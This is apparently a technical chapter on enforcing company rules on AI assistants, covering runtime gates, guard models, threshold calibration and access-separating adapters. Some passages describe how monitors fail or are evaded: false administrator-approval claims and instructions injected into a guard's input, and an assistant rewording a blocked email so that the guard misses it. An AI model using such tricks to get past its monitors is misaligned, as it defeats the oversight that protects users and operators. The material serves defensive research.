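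Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Suppose a company forbids its assistant to send email after a user withdraws the assistant's access. A runtime gate can't prevent the withdrawal, but it can enforce the rule by blocking the next email. Now suppose the company also requires the assistant to delete the user's files within ten minutes of the withdrawal. If the assistant does nothing, it breaks the rule when the ten minutes run out, and the gate has no action to block.

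### A payment that someone must confirm

Suppose management adds a rule that the supplier must eventually send a confirmation after every payment. Ray uses a rule of this form to show where gates fail.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Pay the supplier 1,000 dollars | Pay the supplier 1,000 dollars |
| What follows | A confirmation the next day | No confirmation, ever |
| Result if the payment goes through | The run keeps the rule | The run breaks the rule |

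The two runs are identical up to the point where the gate has to decide whether to allow the payment. If it allows the payment, it fails in run B, because it can't take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with run A, which would have kept the rule. Waiting doesn't help, because even after a year without a confirmation, one could still arrive the next day.

Ray's first theorem generalises this example. A gate is sound if no violation takes effect, and transparent if it never alters a run that would have kept the rule. According to the theorem, a gate that decides before each irreversible action can be sound and transparent if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise which histories the rule permits.

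One half of the proof is to construct a gate that tracks the history and blocks any action that would make the history forbidden, as the company's gate does for the transfer cap.

The other half shows that a runtime gate can enforce only safety properties. If a rule is not a safety property, some endless run x breaks it, even though after any finite number of steps x could still have continued in a way that kept the rule. Suppose the assistant proposes the actions of x one at a time.

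1. When it proposes the nth action, the gate knows only the first n actions of x.
2. Some other run z begins with the same n actions and keeps the rule.
3. A transparent gate must allow those actions in z. Since it has the same information in x, it must allow them there too.

This holds for every n, so the gate allows all of x and the rule is broken. In the example, x is a payment followed by endless other work and no confirmation. Ray also shows that the result still holds if the gate decides at random or replaces the proposed action with another. The theorem assumes the gate's facts are correct, and Ray analyzes a fallible judge's errors separately, using statistics.

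#### Holding the payment back

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can delay actions. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies *edit automata*, monitors that can hold actions back, release them later and insert actions of their own. An earlier report, *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003), gives the example of a market where a customer may take apples and pay for them in either order. The monitor holds back whichever action comes first and releases both when the customer attempts the other. If the customer takes apples but never pays, the sale never goes through.

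An edit automaton could enforce the confirmation rule by holding each payment until its confirmation arrives, but only if the supplier confirms the payment before receiving it. Most suppliers confirm afterwards, so the monitor and the supplier would wait for each other forever. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for email: a monitor can't read the reply to a message before deciding whether to send it. They also prove that edit automata can again enforce only safety properties if the program may act in any order and the monitor must pass on each permitted action before the next one.

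Even a monitor that can delay actions may be unable to enforce a rule when tasks overlap. Suppose the assistant always starts a new payment before the previous one is confirmed. Every payment is eventually confirmed, but there is never a moment when all of them are. A monitor that must preserve the order of actions can therefore never safely release the ones it is holding.

The company would do better to change the rule. Requiring a confirmation within 24 hours would produce a safety property, but a gate couldn't enforce it because the deadline can pass without any action for the gate to block. A gate could instead enforce "no new payment to a supplier while an earlier one is unconfirmed", because it can block the second payment, which would break the rule. This doesn't guarantee any confirmation, but it limits the company's exposure to one unconfirmed payment per supplier. However, an urgent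 second payment may have to wait.

### Finding out whether a rule can ever block anything

A gate may be able to enforce a rule that nobody can fully analyse in advance. Solver checks on Cedar policies can find a rule that never applies to any request. Similarly, Ray asks whether a rule that depends on history would forbid any sequence of actions at all.

The question is *undecidable* for some kinds of rule, meaning that no procedure can answer it correctly in every case. Two counters are enough to cause this if they can go up and down and the rule can test whether they are zero, because a machine with two such counters, known as a Minsky machine, can carry out any computation. Ray turns each program for this machine into a rule that some sequence of actions breaks if and only if the program halts. A procedure that could answer the question for all such rules would therefore also decide which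 programs halt, which Turing proved impossible. The gate can still enforce the rule easily, because it only has to update the counters after each action.

A company could write such a rule without noticing, for example one that tracks the numbers of open orders and unpaid invoices, which both rise and fall. Capping both numbers would make the question decidable again, because only finitely many combinations would remain, but there could be too many to search.

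Transfer caps and withdrawal rules are easier. Ray proves that their analysis is in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. The time may still grow exponentially, so the analysis is tractable in principle but not always fast. Two simplifications make it possible for the transfer cap:

- The day's total never falls, and the rule compares it only with 5,000. All higher totals are therefore equivalent, which leaves 5,002 cases in whole dollars: 0 to 5,000, and "more".
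- Payments to one recipient don't affect another recipient's total. If any sequence of actions breaks the cap, the payments to a single recipient are enough to show it.

A new day starts a new total, so no counter has to go down. If the company let refunds reduce the total, or required that supplier A never receive more than supplier B, Ray's proof would no longer apply. Comparisons between counters can make the problem undecidable again, even if the counters only rise.

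Software can sometimes also decide whether any gate could enforce a rule. Basin and colleagues prove that this question is in PSPACE too, if a finite-state machine can recognise the permitted histories.

### Two compliant runs that together reveal a secret

The calendar rule lets the assistant's offers depend on whether a slot is free, but not on why a slot is busy. Pandey and colleagues built a program that searches for the smallest violation of such a rule, and it found the following pair of runs.

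| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Free slots | 10 and 11 | 10 and 11 |
| Why another slot is busy | Ordinary meeting | Confidential interview |
| Slot offered | 10 | 11 |

In each run the assistant reads the calendar, works out the free slots and offers one of them. The free slots are the same in both runs, so unless the assistant chooses at random, only the hidden reason can explain the different offers.

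To state the rule formally, let p(t) be the request and other permitted inputs in run t, D(t) the free and busy slots, and α(t) the part of the offer that matters, such as the slot, the recipient and any reason given. The rule requires that for any two runs t and t′ of the assistant,

if p(t) = p(t′) and D(t) = D(t′), then α(t) = α(t′).

A gate that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm misses every violation. When t and t′ are the same run, the condition always holds, because every offer is equal to itself. Any alarm about a single run would therefore be false, so the gate never raises one. This is true however the gate decides, so a better model inside it would not help.

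Run B alone should not count as a violation, because an assistant that always offers slot 11 would produce exactly the same run without ever using the hidden reason. Pandey and colleagues extend the argument to assistants that choose at random. For any combination of request, free slots and offer that a gate might observe in one run, they construct two assistants that could have produced it, one that leaks the reason and one that doesn't.

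With access to the assistant's reasoning, the gate might detect a clue, such as a note that slot 10 is too close to the interview. The note would justify suspicion but wouldn't prove a violation, because the assistant might have offered slot 11 anyway.

No additional fact about a single run would be enough for a gate to enforce the calendar rule. In other cases, a gate falls short only because it lacks a fact. Alglave and Cousot prove that a gate can make exactly the right decisions only if situations it can't tell apart always require the same decision. Suppose the login system updates the assistant's access status once a minute. "Active" could then mean that the user still permits access or withdrew it 30 seconds ago, so a sound gate would have to block the email in both cases. A faster update would solve this.

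### Tests with judges, guardrails and live agents

Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models as judges, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model judged ten versions of the calendar case three times, one action at a time. Eight models never blocked an action in these trials. The ninth, Kimi K2.6, blocked an action in 3 of its 30 trials, but also in 1 of 30 trials where the assistant leaked nothing. All nine blocked an obvious violation, forwarding information to an outsider, every time, so they weren't simply permissive.

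When the same models received both runs together, eight flagged the violation in all 30 trials and Llama 4 Maverick did so in 17. The added information improved detection, though comparing runs evidently also takes some skill. The paper doesn't report how often the models would flag a harmless pair, so the perfect scores may partly reflect a tendency to flag any difference.

The researchers also assessed six existing guardrails, including CaMeL, against eight kinds of violation, using the published designs without running the software. The two strongest, Fides and SAFEFLOW, covered seven kinds. None of the six covered the eighth, the kind in the calendar case, because none compares different runs. Bugs might make the actual software do worse on the other seven.

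In a test with a live agent, Qwen3-30B broke a consent rule in 22 of 60 runs. Each disclosure was acceptable on its own, but together they revealed more calendar information than the user had agreed to share. As with the transfer cap, a gate can catch this by keeping a running total. A guard that did so stopped all the violations and blocked none of 120 harmless runs, while a guard that compared each action with the user's stated purpose still allowed 20 violations in 60 runs. The original 22 violations therefore show the weakness of checking actions separately, but they aren't evidence that agents leak hidden reasons. Another agent, Gemma-4, never broke the consent rule, even without a guard.

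The only direct test for such leaks in a live agent found none. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a scheduling task 80 times, changing only the hidden reason between the two conditions. The result is still compatible with violations in up to 3.7 percent of runs. An initial analysis reported a leak because its program counted a word that happened to differ between the replies, even though the replies offered the same slots. Anyone who compares runs has to decide beforehand which differences matter.

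### What the company can do instead

The company could hide the reasons from the assistant. Calendar software can supply a list of free and busy slots, and an offer based only on that list can't depend on the reasons. This turns the calendar rule into an access rule that a gate can enforce, "the part of the system that offers times never reads the reasons". It works only if the reasons don't reach the assistant another way, such as in an email from the job candidate. The assistant also becomes less useful, because it can't move a routine meeting to make room for an urgent one. If it needs the reasons for other tasks, the company has to make the offers in a separate run without them, which requires an extra model call.

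The gate could instead enforce a stricter rule that leaves the assistant no choice, such as "always offer the earliest free slot". It can work out the only permitted offer from the list of free slots, so it can check each run separately. It would block the offer of slot 11 in run B. Schneider points out that a monitor for a stricter rule also enforces the original one, but may stop acceptable runs. Under this rule, the assistant could no longer leave time for travel or choose a slot that suits both people better.

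The company could also accept false alarms and block every offer once the assistant has read a reason. Data-flow labels can have a similar effect, because they may treat an offer as secret even if the assistant would have made the same offer without the secret. If the assistant reads the full calendar at the start of each task, the gate blocks every offer and a person has to review them all.

Finally, before sending an offer, the system could replace the interview with an ordinary meeting, run the assistant again and check whether the offer changes. This at least doubles the number of model calls, and the second run must not send anything. If the assistant chooses partly at random, a single comparison proves little.

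An audit of many runs can detect a difference in frequencies, but some information may already have leaked by then. Suppose the assistant offers slot 11 in 50 percent of runs with an ordinary meeting and 60 percent with an interview. An auditor would need about 390 runs of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a standard test at the 5 percent level. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of runs can settle the question with certainty for every possible assistant.

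Hiding the reasons from the assistant is the best choice for this rule, because a colleague who asks for a meeting rarely needs the assistant to know them. The company can then audit occasionally for reasons that still reach the assistant through its inbox or its memory of earlier conversations.

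## Using a second model for rules that need judgment

People could enforce the personal-data rule by reading every email to a recipient who is not on the approved list, but this would be slow and expensive. The usual alternative is a *guard model*, a second model that reads the policy text and judges whether an input, output or action breaks it. In the company's gate, the guard's verdict would fill in the Cedar field `hasPersonalData`. When management amends the rule, an engineer edits the guard's policy text and doesn't have to retrain any model. But the certificate has to include the guard's error rate, and a rate measured with the old text may be wrong for the new text.

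The company could instead ask the assistant to check its own emails. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared a trained guard with an agent that only had the policy in its prompt. With the guard, attacks succeeded 40 to 44 percent less often, and the system rejected fewer harmless requests. Attacks still succeeded more than half as often as they did without the guard.

### Guards that take the policy as input

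Older guard models sort text into fixed categories of harm. The version of Meta's Llama Guard described in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), for example, has 14. A company can switch a category off, but it must retrain the model to change how the categories are structured. Such a model may detect hate speech well but have no category that matches one company's definition of personal data.

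OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 to judge text against policies that the user writes. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the policy goes into the system message and the text to be judged into the user message. The model reasons in writing, then answers in the format the policy specifies, which can be a single 0 or 1, or a record with the identifiers of the violated rules and a short justification. The guide recommends including definitions, criteria and a few examples close to the boundary between violations and acceptable text. For example, the company might list "Our colleague on the third floor is back from surgery on Monday" as a violation and the headcount of a large office as acceptable. Policies of 400 to 600 tokens seem to work best, and adding more policies to the same prompt lowers accuracy slightly.

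Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, trained smaller guards, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, that read a policy and a conversation and return "pass" or "fail". The user can have the guard reason first, or answer at once and explain afterwards. For the training data, the researchers combined about 5,000 rules, such as a ban on offering discounts, into 40,000 different policies. The table compares the largest guard with other models on six benchmarks of traditional harms and on DynaBench, a test with new policies. The scores are F1 scores, which combine *precision* (the share of flagged cases that are real violations) and *recall* (the share of violations that the guard flags):

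F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Model | Traditional harms, average F1 | DynaBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 72.1 | 13.1 |
| WildGuard | 80.0 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.9 | 70.1 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 81.1 | 73.1 |

Llama Guard and WildGuard are good at the categories they learned and nearly useless on other rules. The training data explain much of this. A 4-billion-parameter model that Hoover and colleagues trained only on traditional harms scored 33.3 on DynaBench, compared with 75.4 for the same model after training on policies.

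The guard model in *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) judges an agent's actions as well as its words. It takes a numbered policy of up to 100 rules and the record of a run, including tool calls and their results, and returns an analysis and the identifiers of all violated rules. Some training examples keep the run and change the policy, while others keep the policy and change what the agent did. The researchers also shuffled the rules and renamed their identifiers so the guard couldn't learn that "rule 4" always means the same thing.

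The 8-billion-parameter AdaGuard judged 89.5 percent of cases correctly on its own test set, against 64.1 percent for DynaGuard. On DynaBench, DynaGuard scored 80.1 percent and AdaGuard scored 76.8 percent. Each guard did better on the benchmark its own developers built, so a company should expect lower accuracy on its own policy than the developers report.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform a model that reads the policy at the time of use. Such a classifier may be the better choice for a rule that hardly ever changes.

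### Whether guards follow the text or their training

A guard could judge most cases correctly without reading the policy closely, because most policies forbid similar things. Flip pairs expose this by requiring opposite verdicts on the same case under two policies. For example, a policy for medical education may allow a nude image that a policy for a family platform forbids. Song, Xu and colleagues built a set of these pairs from images in *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026). The benchmark contains 2,000 cases based on 265 images, and half of the cases use 12 policies that the researchers kept out of training. A guard gets credit for a pair only if both of its verdicts are right. These are the results for the 12 held-out policies.

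| Model | F1 | Flip-pair score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 9.9 | 1.1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 3B | 54.7 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2 | 55.9 |
| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | 67.0 | 70.4 |

GuardReasoner's F1 is almost as high as GPT-5.4's, but it hardly ever changes its verdict when the policy changes. F1 can be very misleading here because, if half the cases are violations, a guard that calls everything a violation has an F1 of 67 and a flip-pair score of zero.

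PolicyShiftGuard owes much of its result to training on matched pairs. Let s(q⁺) be the guard's score for "violation" when the policy forbids the image, and s(q⁻) its score for the same image when the policy allows it. Training reduces the penalty

max(0, m − [s(q⁺) − s(q⁻)]),

which disappears once the two scores differ by at least a margin m. If the guard reacts only to the image, both scores are equal and the penalty stays at m, so the guard can reduce it only by using the policy text. Without this penalty, the average F1 over familiar and held-out policies fell from 76.9 to 59.2.

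Even so, PolicyShiftGuard judged only 69.9 percent of individual cases correctly under held-out policies, compared with 86.3 percent under familiar ones. Gemini got 78.3 percent of the held-out cases right and people got 90 percent. The held-out policies also covered the same seven kinds of risk as the training policies, so a rule about something unrelated might be harder still. Piao and colleagues found a more severe drop in image guards trained on a single policy, which did well under that policy but much worse under others, such as one that forbids pictures of couples kissing.

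The hardest test so far for text is *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), in which a guard must name the exact set of rules that a conversation breaks. Each of the 1,000 conversations has three policies. The first has about 16 rules that the guard can judge independently of one another. The second adds exceptions and conditions that let one rule change the verdict on another, for a total of about 29 rules. The third has about 33 rules with a similar structure, but they use invented concepts that the guard can learn only from the policy. The table gives the percentage of conversations for which each model named exactly the right rules.

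| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| DynaGuard 8B, one rule at a time | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

An exact match is a strict standard. A guard that judged each of 16 rules correctly 96 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right in only 52 percent of conversations (0.96¹⁶). By the same calculation, an exact-match score of 12.9 percent on 33 rules corresponds to about 94 percent accuracy per rule. The answers counted as correct aren't perfect either, because three other models decided them by majority vote, and human experts agreed with a little over 90 percent of the sample they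 reviewed. But even if GPT-5.5 judges 96 percent of individual rules correctly, that is too low for a company that wants to miss at most 1 percent of violations.

Many errors came from matching keywords. When the chatbot quoted or denied a statement, GPT-5.5 sometimes treated the statement as the chatbot's own. A guard with this weakness might flag "We never share anyone's medical details", which contains no personal data. When a rule had an exception, models often matched one phrase that seemed to trigger the exception and missed the context that ruled it out.

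gpt-oss-safeguard did much better on rules with exceptions when it judged one rule at a time, with the relevant context already arranged. The company has already split its policy into separate conditions, so it can give the guard only the definition of personal data and its exceptions. Judging rules separately takes more model calls when there are many, but only one of the company's rules needs a guard.

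More training on policy text doesn't automatically produce a guard that follows new policies. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard on safety cases rewritten as prompts, conversations and records of agents' actions. Adding examples with policy texts raised its F1 from 64.78 to 70.26 on PolicyGuardBench, but only from 74.93 to 75.32 on DynaBench and from 66.40 to 66.54 on ATBench, a test of agent safety. The added policies came from PolicyGuardBench's own training set, so the guard probably learned that benchmark's kind of policy more than how to apply policies in general. DynaGuard's much more varied policies did help with unseen rules, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show that variety was the reason.

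The company therefore can't assume that an edit to the policy text has changed the guard's behaviour. Suppose management decides that work phone numbers no longer count as personal data. An engineer should collect emails whose only personal detail is a work number and run the guard on them with both versions of the text. The guard should flag them under the old text and pass them under the new one. The test also needs some emails with private numbers, which the guard should flag under both versions.

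### Missed violations and false blocks

A guard can fail by missing a violation or by blocking something harmless, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. AdaGuard's test set contained 500 violations and 500 compliant cases. GPT-5.2 missed 31 violations and flagged 208 compliant cases, while the 8-billion-parameter AdaGuard missed 89 violations and flagged 16 compliant cases. AdaGuard was more accurate overall, but a company that cares mostly about catching violations might still prefer GPT-5.2.

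If a guard returns a score, the company can choose its own balance between missed violations and false blocks by setting a threshold. The gate blocks every email that scores at or above it. Lowering the threshold reduces the *miss rate*, the share of violations that get through, but raises the *false-block rate*, the share of compliant emails that the gate stops. Plotting one rate against the other for every threshold gives a curve.

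Ray proves that a best possible curve exists for any given information. To see why, suppose the guard can only sort emails to unapproved recipients into four kinds.

| What the guard can tell | Share of violations | Share of compliant emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a person and a private fact | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| Names a person only | 30% | 18% | 1.7 |
| Refers to someone indirectly | 8% | 20% | 0.4 |
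| Refers to nobody | 2% | 60% | 0.03 |

The best rule blocks the kinds with the highest ratios first, because they stop the most violations for each compliant email wrongly blocked. Blocking the top two kinds gives a miss rate of 10 percent and a false-block rate of 20 percent. Blocking the first and third instead is worse on both measures, with a miss rate of 32 percent and a false-block rate of 22 percent. To reach a miss rate of 5 percent, the gate must also block five-eighths of the indirect references at random, which raises the false-block rate to 32.5 percent.

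No program wrapped around this guard can do better than the best curve if it receives only the kind of email. It could ask the guard twice, add a second threshold or apply a complicated formula, but it would still block some share of each kind, and the best curve already accounts for every way of doing that. Ray's Theorem 2 generalizes this to any rule or combination of judges that uses the same information, as long as the gate's decisions don't affect the information it receives.

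The theorem still allows new information to improve the results. A staff list might show that only one person works on the third floor, which would separate some revealing references from harmless ones. A second guard can also help if its score adds information that the first guard's score lacks. A better model may extract more information from the same email, because one guard's score rarely captures everything in the text. But if a vendor's filter only processes the existing guard's scores, the company shouldn't expect fewer misses at the same false-block rate, unless the company was using those scores badly before.

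### Calibrating the guard for the personal-data rule

Suppose the company wants to miss at most 1 percent of violations of the personal-data rule. *Conformal prediction*, a statistical method based on the ranks of past scores, gives a threshold that meets this target without assuming anything about the guard's accuracy.

1. Collect n emails to unapproved recipients that do contain personal data, as judged by people.
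2. Run the guard on each and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Let ε be the permitted miss rate and compute k = ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
4. Use the kth lowest score as the threshold, and block every email that scores at least that much.

The argument concerns the next violation. If it resembles the n old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1. The gate misses it only if it ranks among the lowest k, and the chance of that is at most

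k / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.01 and n = 99, k is 1, so the threshold is the lowest score among the 99 labelled violations. With n = 98, k is 0 and none of the labelled scores can serve as the threshold, because the next violation would have a 1 in 99 chance of scoring below all of them, which is slightly more than 1 percent. The only threshold that satisfies the guarantee then blocks every email to an unapproved recipient, however good the guard is.

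With exactly 99 examples, the threshold is the lowest score, so a single difficult example determines it. If the guard gives the sentence about the colleague's surgery a score of 0.04, the gate must block everything that scores 0.04 or higher, probably including many harmless emails. With 999 examples, the threshold is the tenth lowest score, so one odd example matters much less.

Ray's experiment shows how easily this happens. The test had 35 violations, and Ray used half of them at a time, at most 18, to set thresholds for 23 judges. A 5 percent target miss rate needs at least 19 violations, so every judge's threshold was set to block everything. With a 10 percent target, a judge based on the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1 percent of violations but wrongly blocked 78 percent of the compliant cases. The method guarantees a miss rate, but the false-block rate depends on the judge's quality.

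#### What the promise covers

The 1 percent is an average over possible sets of labelled examples. With 99 examples, the company's threshold has about a 37 percent chance (0.99⁹⁹) of having a true miss rate above 1 percent, and about a 5 percent chance of having one above 3 percent. To guarantee a miss rate for one particular threshold, the company needs a confidence bound like those used for pass-fail tests.

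The promise also applies to each violation separately. If a task can include ten emails and the company wants at most a 1 percent chance of any leak during the task, the simplest method allows each email a tenth of that risk, which requires 999 labelled violations. Ray shows that the company can avoid dividing the risk by calibrating on whole tasks, but then it has to collect and label whole tasks.

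Most importantly, the promise assumes that future violations resemble the labelled ones. The company may not have 99 real leaks to learn from, and examples that employees or a model invent may be easier to recognise than real ones. Ray tested an attack by adding to the judges' input a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, this raised the share of violations missed by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. An attacker might also put instructions to the guard in an email. When OpenAI tested whether a user message could trick the model into granting access against its system message, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b resisted in 73 percent of cases and the 20b version in 51 percent. This test used the models as chatbots, which isn't their intended use, so the rates for a guard could differ.

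The company could allow for attacks by setting a stricter target, but only if it could prove a limit on how much an attack can raise the miss rate. If that limit were 0.5 percentage points, the company could calibrate to 0.5 percent and still promise 1 percent. Tests can't prove such a limit, because an untested attack might raise the rate more, and the increases Ray measured are already far too large for this approach.

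#### Why a new rule needs a new threshold

After a rule change, the old examples no longer represent future violations, for two reasons. First, if management extends "personal data" to include photographs of employees' desks, an email with only such a photograph becomes a violation, but none of the labelled examples is like it. Second, the guard reads the new text, so it may give different scores even to emails whose status hasn't changed. The old threshold was set by rank among the scores the guard gave under the old text, so it may no longer be valid.

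The guard can therefore start using a new rule immediately, but the certificate requires a new calibration. A program can do part of this work by rerunning the guard on the old emails. If the new definition is narrower, people only have to remove the examples that no longer count, provided enough remain. If it is broader, they must add examples of the new kind, in about the proportion expected in use. In the meantime, the company can have a person approve every email to an unapproved recipient. Replacing the guard or the assistant also requires a new calibration, because a new guard gives different scores and a new assistant writes different emails.

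Evidence from UNIGUARD suggests that confidence thresholds chosen on development cases fail on new material. Pham and colleagues chose a threshold at which their guard would decide at least 80 percent of development cases itself and pass the rest to a person or a stronger model. On three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies, a version trained without a penalty for misplaced confidence decided only 34 to 42 percent of cases. The version trained with the penalty decided 73 to 78 percent, still below the target.

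### How blocking changes what the model proposes next

The calculations so far assume that the gate doesn't affect which emails the assistant writes. But an assistant usually learns that the gate has blocked its email, and it may try again. If the guard blocks "Our colleague on the third floor is back from surgery on Monday", the assistant might send "You can reach him again from Monday", which is harmless to most readers. Or it might write "The man by the lifts had his operation", which reveals the same fact in words that the guard may not recognise. Neither version would appear in runs without a gate, because the first email would have gone out.

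Ray proves that collecting more runs without a gate can't solve the problem. Two assistants can behave identically as long as nothing blocks them, and a guard can be equally accurate for both, but after a block one assistant stops and the other proposes a new violation. Keeping the second one safe requires more blocking, but ungated runs contain no blocks, so the company can't tell from them which assistant it has.

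Ray ran a small agent on 949 tasks with hidden malicious instructions, once without a gate and once with each of two gates.

| | Attacks that succeeded | Tool calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 45 of 949 | None | 25.4% |
| Gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge | 4 of 949 | 78% | 18.0% |
| Gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge | 30 of 949 | 12% | 24.3% |

The gate that used the 3-billion-parameter judge stopped most attacks mainly by stopping most calls. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks, each run with and without the other gate, that gate prevented 29 attacks that succeeded without it, but 22 other attacks succeeded only when it was on. Ray attributes these 22 to the gate's effect on the agent's later behaviour. If the agent chooses its words partly at random, some such differences could appear even between two ungated runs, so 22 may overstate the effect.

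A guard's feedback can also help a model correct its answers. When Hoover and colleagues gave another model, Ministral-8B, DynaGuard's explanation of each violation and let it revise its answer, the share of answers that followed all the instructions rose from 57.3 to 63.8 percent. But an explanation that helps an assistant correct an email also reveals which wording to avoid, so the revised email may pass the guard without complying with the rule.

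The labelled violations used to set the conformal threshold should therefore come from runs with the gate on, including second and third attempts. Changing the threshold changes those attempts again, so the company should test the final setting in new gated runs before relying on it. A simpler solution is to end the task at the first block and hand it to a person. Until then, the gate has allowed everything, so the assistant has behaved exactly as it would have without a gate, and ungated runs are a valid guide. But the company loses the tasks that the assistant could have finished with a harmless second email, and it still has to watch for users who reword a blocked request and start again.

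## Withdrawing access to what the model has already learned

Only the personnel department may learn employees' salaries from the assistant, but fine-tuning has already put those salaries into the weights. The assistant can answer a question about pay without calling a tool, so a runtime gate has no action to block.

### Why documents are easier to protect than weights

Suppose the salaries were only in documents. Many assistants use *retrieval*, in which software searches a document store for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, state the condition for doing this safely. If S_u is the set of document groups that user u may read, and C(S_u) contains all the passages in those groups, then every passage c that the software adds must satisfy

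c ∈ C(S_u).

The system checks the user's login against a list of permissions and withholds any passage the user may not see, so the model never receives that passage and can't reveal it. When the rule changes, an engineer edits the list, and the new rule applies from the next question.

The permission check has to happen before the text reaches the model. In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two models complete medical records without any permission rules. In about 97 percent of cases, the answers disclosed information that the user was not allowed to see.

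Training spreads each fact over many weights, which the model also uses for other things, so an engineer can't find an employee's salary and delete it as one would delete a row in a database. The company's other options depend on how much it prepared before the rule changed.

### A separate adapter for each group

The most reliable method requires the company to separate the data before training. An *adapter* is a small set of added weights that stores the result of fine-tuning while the original weights stay fixed. In the most common kind, LoRA, a layer with the original weights W₀ uses

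W = W₀ + BA,

where B and A are two narrow matrices and training changes only these two. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With B 16 columns wide and A 16 rows high, the adapter for that layer contains about 131,000, less than 1 percent as many.

*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan et al., 2024) divides documents into groups by who may read them and trains one adapter per group. When a user asks a question, the system excludes the adapters that user may not use and picks the most relevant of the rest. If the company had trained one adapter on the payroll documents and others on everything else, it could enforce the new rule simply by reserving the payroll adapter for the personnel department.

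This guarantees by construction that a colleague outside the personnel department can't learn anything about salaries from the model, whatever they ask. If everyone's salary had been different, the payroll adapter would be different, but W₀ and the other adapters would be the same, so the colleague would get the same answers with the same probabilities. This is the noninterference property that Garby and colleagues proved for programs, applied here to training data.

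The argument has three conditions:

- No document in the other groups reveals salaries. A budget in the finance folder could break this condition.
- The login system assigns each user to the right groups.
- The choice of adapter doesn't depend on restricted data.

AdapterSwap doesn't strictly meet the last condition, because Fleshman and colleagues used sample documents from every group to fit the program that picks adapters. A fixed table linking logins to adapters, as in Jayaraman and colleagues' system, avoids this.

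Fleshman and colleagues measured the effect by having four models complete documents from 21 websites. They report *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. A perplexity of 3 means that the model was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. Perplexity was between 1.9 and 4.2 with the right adapter and between 15.2 and 68.0 without it. The adapters therefore hold much of what the models learned about the documents, but the guarantee comes from the separation and would hold even if the difference in perplexity were small.

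Deleting a whole adapter removes everything that only that adapter learned. To remove a single document, the company has to retrain the adapter on the other documents in its group. Fleshman and colleagues found this up to 80 times more efficient than fine-tuning on the whole collection.

#### Combining and redrawing groups

A manager may need the knowledge of several groups at once, but combining adapters often makes the answers much worse. When Fleshman and colleagues averaged the two most relevant adapters instead of using the best one, the perplexity of Gemma-7B rose from 3.1 to 588, and with three adapters it was 1,456. The other three models also got worse, though much less.

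Jayaraman and colleagues compared three ways of serving a user with access to two groups. They measured how much more accurately the model answered questions about those groups with the user's adapters than with another group's. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of factual questions, the gap was 20 percentage points when both adapters ran together, 18 when the researchers merged them into one, and 59 when they trained a new adapter on both groups' data.

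Training a new adapter for each combination of groups works best but can take a lot of compute. Ten groups have 1,023 possible combinations, although a real company would need far fewer. Withdrawing a group's data also becomes harder. If every combination had an adapter, each group's data would be in 512 of them, and the company would have to delete or retrain them all.

A new rule may also divide an existing group of documents. If the company had trained one adapter on all personnel documents and later restricted salaries to the three people who run payroll, the adapter would contain some facts that the rest of the department may see and some that it may not. The company would have to split the documents and train two new adapters. Separate adapters therefore avoid retraining only when a new rule changes who may use a group without changing what belongs to it.

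#### Auditing the separation

The software may not implement the separation correctly, so Jayaraman and colleagues also propose an audit score. The auditor activates one group's adapter and uses the model's confidence to distinguish that group's training documents from another group's. A score of 1 means the auditor can always tell them apart, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With one active adapter, their best tests scored close to 1 on all five datasets. They count this as a success because the model responds to the other group's documents as it would to text it wasn't trained on.

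Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, use the same score but treat 0.5 as the ideal, because it would mean the training documents left no recognisable trace. They found about 0.61 for merged adapters and concluded that merging doesn't strictly isolate groups. Under Jayaraman and colleagues' reading, 0.61 is also a poor result, but because it is too low rather than too high. The merged adapters answered at most about 1 percent of the test questions correctly, so they may have learned too little to be distinguishable.

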